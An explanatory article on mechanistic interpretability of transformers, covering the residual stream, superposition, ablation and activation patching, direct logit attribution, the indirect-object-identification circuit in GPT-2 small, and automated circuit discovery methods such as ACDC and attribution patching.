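# Describing what a transformer computes as an algorithm when its residual stream is in superposition

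## The residual stream, superposition and what an algorithm-level model claims

An algorithm-level model of a neural network is a short description, in variables and steps, of how the network arrives at its output. Proposing such a model means claiming that each variable corresponds to some part of the network's internal values, and each step to something the weights do. Writing these descriptions is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

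Every part of a transformer adds its output to one shared vector for each token. This makes the computation easier to describe, because it can be split into a sum of those outputs. But the vector may carry more pieces of information than it has dimensions, and then the meanings of the terms are harder to separate than the terms themselves.

### One token through a transformer block

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and each word is one token. At the last position, the model starts with the vector for "in". It then updates this vector through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. To predict "Rome",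 the final vector must give "Rome" a high score when the model multiplies it by its last matrix, the unembedding.

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one. To do this at "in", it multiplies the vector there by a query matrix and the vectors at all these positions by a key matrix. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head also multiplies each vector by a value matrix, which shortens it to perhaps 64 or 128 numbers. It takes the weighted average of these short vectors, and an output matrix brings the average back to full length. The model adds the result to the vector at "in". If most of the weight fell on "Colosseum", the vector at "in" now includes a transformed copy of some of the information from that position.

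The MLP layer treats each position separately. One matrix turns the vector into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron alone. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones as they are. A second matrix turns the neurons' values back into a vector of the original length, and the model adds that too. For one block, with h as the vector that enters it:

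h′ = h + head₁(h) + head₂(h) + …

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Repeating this for every block shows that the final vector equals the starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Each component, meaning a head or an MLP layer, reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector, while the stream itself does no processing.

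Because each component adds its output to the stream, what it writes stays there until another component cancels it. A head in layer 2 can therefore directly affect the MLP in layer 30, and the product of the head's output matrix and the MLP's input matrix, called their virtual weight, gives the strength of the link. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rotating the MLP neurons' activations would change the result, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

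Space in the stream is scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear old information from the stream by writing its negative.

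A transformer normalises the scale of the residual stream vector before each component reads it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, for a fixed input, this is little more than multiplication by one number. Most analysts fold the normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. But the number changes from input to input, so the same vector written to the stream can count for more in one sentence than in another.

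The other qualification is that some recent models no longer have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with "manifold-constrained hyper-connections", which widen the stream into several parallel copies and mix them at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the update as

x_new = H_res x + H_postᵀ F(H_pre x)

where x holds all the streams, H_pre combines them into one input for the layer F, H_post distributes the layer's output among them, and H_res mixes the old contents. Unrolling this still gives a sum, but each term now carries a product of all the later mixing matrices. Peng and colleagues note that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly.

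### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a landmark. There is no settled definition. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and causally affect related behaviour, which rules out patterns that an analyst can detect but the network never uses. Most work also assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space, which has held up well for many features but fails for some. Under this assumption, if each feature i has unit direction wᵢ and is active with strength xᵢ, the stream is approximately x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, and the dot product of the stream with wᵢ estimates xᵢ.

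A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. The cost appears when one expands the reading of feature i:

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of xⱼ times wᵢ · wⱼ)

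The first term is the correct answer. The rest is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with wᵢ.

In a simple example, three features A, B and C have unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) identifies this equilateral triangle as the best arrangement when the three features are equally important and equally rare. The table gives the readings of A, B and C for different combinations of active features, before and after a ReLU.

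| Active features | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C all at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference in B and C is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the network recovers A exactly. In this case, storing three features in two dimensions causes no error. When A and B are equally active, each halves the other's reading. If B is much weaker than A, B's reading falls to zero. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the network recovers none of them.

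Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active independently with probability p. When A is active, the chance that at least one of the others is also active is 1 − (1 − p)², which is about 2% for p = 0.01 and 75% for p = 0.5. A real residual stream has many more features and much smaller overlaps, so the sum of many small errors matters more than a single large one.

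Two details of the example carry over to real models. First, the ReLU removes negative readings, and the residual stream has no ReLU of its own. An MLP neuron can filter out a reading of −0.5, but a head's value matrix is linear and passes it on. Second, a wrong reading does not always mean lost information. Every point in the plane can be written in exactly one way as a sum of at most two of the three directions, with non-negative strengths. Someone who knows that at most two features are active can therefore recover both strengths from the vector, even though the simple dot products are wrong. Methods that search for sparse decompositions rely on this kind of uniqueness.

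### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links between meanings.

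Olah and colleagues took their example of superposition from the same network. One of its layers has a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, the same condition as in the triangle.

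"Polysemantic" describes an observation and superposition is one explanation for it, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. A neuron can also look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, and the features don't interfere because their directions are orthogonal. A network can also multiply x by y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. An observer who varies x and y one at a time will see neurons that respond to both. Finally, a neuron may look polysemantic because it tracks one coherent quantity for which the observer has no word.

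The difference matters in practice because a change of coordinates completely separates the two rotated features, but no rotation can do that when there are more features than dimensions. Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. Extracting many interpretable features with a sparse dictionary method doesn't settle the matter either, since such methods can do so without superposition. The hypothesis remains plausible given how crowded the stream is, but the amount of interference in a particular model needs to be measured.

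### Four descriptions of one network

One can describe the same network at several levels, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one level as evidence for another. A small example is a two-layer transformer, with attention heads and no MLP layers, that continues repeated sequences, so given the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C.

The input-output behaviour is a list of prompts and predictions, or a summary such as "continues repeated sequences". Tests establish it for the inputs they cover.

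An algorithm adds intermediate steps. Here the steps might be to find the previous occurrence of the current token, then copy the token that came after it. We can state these steps without mentioning heads or matrices, and implement them in a few lines of ordinary code.

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or features as nodes and flows of information as edges. In this model, a head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also holds the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in the second layer finds that position and copies C. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

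The full weights determine everything the network does on every input, and explain very little to a human reader.

These levels resemble those of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically implemented. Separating the algorithm from the circuit can be useful. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with apparently different circuits for modular addition share one abstract algorithm. But the boundaries between levels are not sharp. The same paper places its shared algorithm at Marr's computational level, which would normally describe the problem, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

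To make a claim about a network, an algorithm-level model needs both an algorithm and a mapping from the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these the "what" and the "where" of an explanation. The mapping must be consistent, meaning that running part of the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

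The exclusive-or function (XOR) illustrates how an algorithm-level model goes beyond matching a network's outputs. XOR takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes "x or y" and "x and y", then returns 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another computes "x and not y" and "y and not x", then returns 1 if either is true. Their outputs agree on all four inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but they imply different things about the network's internals. If a network uses the first algorithm, some place in it holds the value of "x and y", and forcing that value to 1 on the input (1, 0) should change the output from 1 to 0. The second algorithm has no such variable, so it doesn't imply this. To propose an algorithm-level model is to claim that its variables exist at stated places in the network, and that changing them there has the same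 effects as changing them in the algorithm. This relation between algorithm and network is formally called causal abstraction.

Even this may leave several candidates. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, small enough for them to enumerate its possible circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and these had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be. In total, 159 placements passed the intervention test perfectly, some for each algorithm. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, at least up to four gates.

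These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same enumeration on a language model. Still, given this result, anyone who shows that an algorithm fits should at least test the obvious alternatives, since others may fit too.

### Ablation and activation patching

Testing claims about the inside of a network requires changing something there. Two interventions account for most of the evidence in this field.

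Ablation removes a unit's contribution and measures how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the unit's output with zeros, which is simple, but zero has no special meaning for most components. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers were trained with that vector always present, and deleting it gives them a stream unlike any they normally receive. The output may then collapse even if the head has nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, the submodel extracted with zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well.

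Mean ablation replaces the unit's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's output on another input and averages the effect over many draws. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference set. If every reference prompt is an English sentence about a city, the information that the text is English survives the ablation. The reference set therefore determines what the experiment tests, and an ablation result is hard to interpret if the report doesn't describe that set.

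Mean ablation and resampling can also give different results, because mean ablation substitutes the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of substituting different activations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses this distinction. Suppose a unit outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later layer uses only its absolute value. Mean ablation sets the unit to 0, a value it never produces, which changes the later layer's result from 1 to 0 and makes the unit's sign appear to matter. Resampling leaves the result at 1, correctly showing that the sign is irrelevant.

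Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites a chosen activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one, and checks how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each layer shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. It does not show where the model handles anything the two prompts share, such as the language or the fact that the answer is a place. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would test for the language instead.

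What copying an activation tests depends on the direction. The clean prompt shows the behaviour and the corrupted prompt does not. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one (noising) tests whether an activation is necessary, and copying from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If unit C fires only when A and B both do, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but restoring only one has no effect. If C fires when either A or B does, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. Real models show this second pattern in backup heads, which take over when an analyst disables the head that normally does a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this kind of backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that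 a unit is unimportant.

Superposition complicates both interventions. In the triangle example, when only B is active, at strength 1, an analyst might ablate feature A by deleting the part of the vector that lies along A's direction. This lowers the reading of B from 1 to 0.75 because the two directions overlap, although ablating an inactive feature should change nothing. Subtracting only A's contribution, which is zero here, would avoid the damage, but that requires knowing the true strengths of the features. Patching a whole head replaces every feature the head writes, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

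### From the sum to an algorithm

These difficulties lead to the usual order of work. An analyst first writes the model's output as a sum over components, which is exact apart from the normalisation and needs no assumption about features. The analyst then estimates the interference in the parts of the stream that matter for the behaviour, to determine whether each term in the sum can be interpreted on its own. If a head's output mixes many features, the analyst has to use neurons, learned directions, larger subspaces or pieces of the weight matrices as units instead. The analyst can state the algorithm and test it by intervention only after finding units that its variables can refer to.

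The last decision is how much detail to keep, which affects what the description can show. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, once with heads and MLP layers as units and once with individual neurons. With heads and MLP layers, under their main method, a median of 88.6% of the components in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's other examples. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, so these coarse circuits mostly picked out components that every task needs. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the median overlap between examples fell to 3.9%, so they changed too much from one prompt to the next to describe the task as a whole.

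## Writing the output as a sum of heads and MLP layers

GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that featured in much of the early work, gives a concrete case of the sum over components. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. Its final residual stream vector at any position is

x = e + (the outputs of 144 heads) + (the outputs of 12 MLP layers)

where e is the embedding, the starting vector for the token and its position. That makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms. (Each attention layer also adds a constant bias vector, which belongs to no particular head.)

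A token's logit is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. It equals the dot product of the normalised x with the token's unembedding vector. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so with the normalisation held fixed, each logit also splits into 157 numbers. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this split to measure each component's direct contribution to a prediction.

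This sum alone doesn't describe the algorithm, because the output of a head in layer 10 depends on everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream. Tracing those dependencies requires expanding each term in the sum.

### Path expansion in attention-only models

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues worked out how far this expansion can go when a transformer has attention layers and no MLP layers. A head's query and key matrices, which set where it reads, act separately from its value and output matrices, which set what it moves. Multiplying each pair gives W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head's output at position i is

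head(i) = the sum, over positions j, of Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j. With the attention weights held constant, this is linear in x. So one can run the model once, record every attention weight, and treat the recorded values as fixed numbers.

In a one-layer model, xⱼ is just W_E tⱼ, where W_E is the embedding matrix and tⱼ marks which token stands at position j. With W_U for the unembedding, this gives

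logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + (the sum, over heads h and positions j, of Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ)

Both matrix products map the vocabulary to itself, so one can read them without knowing how the stream represents anything. The direct path, W_U W_E, depends only on the current token, so it can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The head's OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, describes how attending to any given token affects every logit. The head's QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any two tokens.

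The QK and OV circuits together describe rules about three tokens, such as raising the logit of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" came earlier. But the OV circuit doesn't depend on the current token, so a head that raises the logits for both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise them for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. The description is complete but long, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries.

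For two layers, write H₁ and H₂ for the attention layers as linear maps, with their attention weights fixed. The model then applies

(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

The term H₂H₁ covers information that one head moves and a later head moves again. Its matrix contains the product of the two heads' OV matrices, which is the virtual weight between them. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. A first-layer head can also change where a later head attends by feeding its queries or keys, and an induction head depends on this influence through its keys. Because the sum treats attention weights as fixed, it doesn't show this influence unless the QK circuit is expanded as well.

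Such links can be measured from the weights without running the model. Elhage and colleagues divided the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of their separate sizes, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, this appeared to show a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. They later found a bug in the calculation, and the corrected figure shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even a correct virtual weight only gives the strength of a possible link, because the earlier head may write nothing of consequence on a particular prompt.

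At each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore has 13¹² paths, about 2.3 × 10¹³. Only 144 go through exactly one head and 9,504 through two, while about three-quarters go through 11 or 12. The expansion is useful in practice only if the short paths account for most of the model's performance. They did in the two-layer model. When Elhage and colleagues reran it with the recorded attention weights but without the virtual heads, the loss barely changed, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

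The expansion fails for MLP layers because applying a nonlinear function to a sum generally doesn't give the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. If two paths bring the values 1 and −1 to a ReLU neuron, it outputs 0, but applying the ReLU to each value separately and adding the results gives 1 + 0 = 1. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

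In a full transformer, each component's input is still the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. If we draw an edge for each term in each of these sums, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The goal of most circuit searches is to find a small subset of these edges.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses only the final sum. It multiplies each component's output by the unembedding to get how much that component raised or lowered a token's logit. Analysts usually compare two tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

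Suppose a model with a two-dimensional residual stream is given the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Normalisation divides the final stream vector by the root mean square of its entries, which here is 2.06. The unembedding vectors are (2, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "Paris", so the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with (2, −2).

| Term | Output | "Rome" minus "Paris" | Divided by 2.06 | True loss if this term is removed |
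|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Head A | (2, 0.5) | 3 | 1.46 | 2.24 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0.5) | −2 | −0.97 | −0.82 |
| MLP layer | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sum | (2.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.97 | |

Head A favours "Rome" by 3 and head B cancels two-thirds of that, but we couldn't see either effect from the total of 2 alone. The attribution doesn't show why head B opposes head A. Head B might be responding to something in the prompt that suggests Paris, making the model less confident in general, or removing information that later layers no longer need.

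*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this method to a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Attribution showed that certain heads lower a digit's score throughout a column that already contains it and slightly raise it in neighbouring columns. Mean ablation of one such head supported this reading, with an effect on suppression of 1.43 logits in the columns the head covers and −0.17 in a control.

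### Normalisation, erasure and self-repair

The last two columns of the table differ because attribution keeps the normalisation scale from the original run, whereas removing a term changes it. The embedding favours neither city, but removing it shortens the final vector, so normalisation divides the other terms by a smaller number and their contributions grow.

The error is large in real models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the attribution with the true direct effect for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The average difference was 49% of the direct effect's average size.

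They also removed the cause, LayerNorm, which is GPT-2's form of normalisation and divides each vector by its own standard deviation. They extended Heimersheim's earlier work on the smallest model, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation layer at a time and fine-tuning the model after each step. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On text without unfamiliar tokens, the final loss was 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best comparison model. Attribution became exact because the scale no longer varied. The new models are useful for study, but their internals are only similar to those of the originals, so a circuit found in a new model still needs to be checked in the original.

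Some neurons affect the output by changing the LayerNorm scale. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium contains neurons that shift all logits about equally, so their attributed effect on the difference between any two logits is almost zero. They still make the model less confident, because a large output from them increases the scale, which shrinks every logit difference. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three of these neurons, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the version without LayerNorm didn't change.

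The contributions add up to the correct total for any fixed scale, so a correct total does not rule out this error. A better check is to subtract each large term in turn and recompute the normalisation.

A different problem arises when later heads erase what a component wrote. Attribution still assigns that component a large effect, even though almost none of its output reaches the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in a four-layer model. They used the projection ratio, a · b / ‖b‖², to measure how much of a head's output b remained in the residual stream a. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it.

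To test whether these six heads were responding to the first-layer head, the researchers subtracted that head's output from their value inputs. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading that output.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts designed to make attribution misleading, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Attribution credited the first-layer head with a substantial part of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attributed contribution stayed the same, so it could not have come from anything in the sentence. The contributions of other high-scoring heads changed sharply under this test. A large contribution that hardly varies with the prompt may therefore be misleading, especially if a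 group of later heads has a matching negative one. Adding the contributions of the writing and erasing heads together gives a better estimate of their effect.

Attribution can also disagree with ablation without either being wrong. If nothing compensates for the loss of a head, ablating it should change the logit by exactly its direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compared the two for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. For many heads in the later layers, the logit changed by less than the direct effect because later components partly compensated for the loss. Reporting both numbers makes this self-repair visible. It was incomplete and varied from token to token. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them, so the compensation came from the final normalisation.

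### Is the residual stream linear?

People often call the residual stream linear to justify other methods, such as the logit lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the model to see which token scores highest at that point. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture does not justify these methods.

If the outputs of all components are the columns of a matrix H, the stream is H times a vector of ones, which is linear in H. This formula doesn't predict how the final vector changes when a vector v is added to the stream after some layer. Every later component takes the altered stream as input and passes it through its nonlinearities, so the later columns of H change too, and the total change need not be v or any simple function of v. Linearity in this sense doesn't even require residual connections. In a network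 without them, the last layer's output is also a weighted sum of all layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the others.

The objection is correct about interventions, and self-repair is a measured example of later columns changing. But one step in the objection depends on the architecture. Hewitt places a normalisation after the MLP layer's second matrix and concludes that the layer's output is not linear even in its neurons' activations. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models instead normalise before each component. The output of an MLP layer is then exactly a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation.

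The sum is still an exact account of a run that has already happened. With the normalization scale fixed at its value from that run, the contributions add up to the logits, and the step from the final stream to the logits is linear. Empirically, adding a vector partway through a model also often has roughly the intended effect, and Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make functions with this property easier to learn. But separate evidence is needed to claim that the stream at layer 6 already "contains" the answer, or to predict what would happen if a component behaved differently.

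### Finding a circuit by hand

Describing a circuit means making claims of that kind, so finding one requires interventions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known early example, a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The proposed algorithm is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

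The researchers worked backwards from the logits using a technique they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output everywhere, so it mixes the head's direct effect with its effect through other heads. Path patching isolates the link from one sending head to one receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all activations.
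2. Run the original prompt again, with every head held at its saved value except the sender, which takes its value from the other prompt. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver's input would be in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues first took the logits as the receiver and found that only a few heads mattered. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) supported the correct name, while 10.7 and 11.10 opposed it. They next took the queries of the three supporting heads as the receiver, then the values of the heads found in that step, and continued back towards the input. In total, they found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

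| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
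| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Supply the keys that the induction heads match |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are ablated |

Knowing that two heads are connected isn't enough to tell what information passes between them. To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, the researchers patched in their outputs from prompts that changed the names, the order of the names, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal is 1 if intact and −1 if inverted, and the name signal is 0 if the names are random. So the heads mostly send information about where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it is. The induction heads usually continue a repeated sequence, but here they contribute to the position signal, and a head may serve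 several functions at once.

Mean-ablating all heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. This drop is the circuit's faithfulness score. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1, so the missing heads could not be detected from the faithfulness score.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything relevant, then ablating some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose ablation made the logit differences of the circuit and the model diverge by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

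The description also omits the MLP layers, which ran normally throughout. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first left the behaviour largely intact, but ablating all of these later layers together destroyed it. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route the names but leaves the MLP layers' contribution unspecified.

The most surprising result was self-repair. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, other heads compensated, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suggested that dropout might be responsible, because randomly disabling parts of a network during training rewards redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* later found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the compensation to the two negative name movers, which suppress names that earlier heads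 have promoted. When those earlier heads are ablated, there is less to suppress, so the negative contribution shrinks. The backup heads compensate through a different mechanism.

Even the 87% depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test while ablating edges instead of whole heads, using resampled values instead of means, and changing the number of prompts used to compute each mean. All of these choices changed the score, and some variants gave scores above 100% or below zero. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than means.

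The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the circuit and its main head classes when asked, so an agent might recall the circuit from memory instead of discovering it. GPT-5 wrongly described the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the repeated name's logit, whereas in the original account they act by redirecting the name movers' attention.

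### Automating the search

Path patching by hand was slow, and in 2023 researchers began to automate it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph of edges and works from the output back to the input. For each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the model's output distribution moves from the original. If the increase is below a threshold τ, the algorithm deletes the edge permanently and tests later edges in the reduced graph. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

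On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier manual work had found all 68. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, because removing a head that lowers the score looks like an improvement. With a measure based on the whole output distribution, it found them only at very small values of τ. On two toy models with known circuits, ACDC did badly when it replaced the values on removed edges with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The order in which it visited the edges also affected the result in at least one case. Conmy and colleagues caution that the manual circuits they used as the standard were imperfect.

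ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. For an edge with value e_clean on the original prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the metric L is

ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every edge at once, and the analyst keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC overall.

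But the scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching. On one task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to overstate them by about a factor of two. A linear estimate is inaccurate wherever the function bends. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input falls from 0.5 to −2, its output drops by 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of 2.5. The gradient is also zero at the original prompt for any metric that measures distance from the original output, so the method cannot use such a metric. Syed and colleagues recommended using the fast method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

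Normalisation seemed a likely source of these errors, but Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which suggests that the model's other nonlinearities cause them. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later variant by Hanna and colleagues as the next step in this line of work. This variant integrates the gradients instead of relying on a single one. In the ReLU example, averaging the gradient over the interval from 0.5 to −2 gives exactly the right answer.

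Even with better gradients, methods that score edges separately miss interactions between them. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, consider two edges that enter the same component. For small changes m₁ and m₂ along these edges, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately m₁ᵀQm₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's input. Unless this term is zero, the importance of one edge depends on the change along the other.

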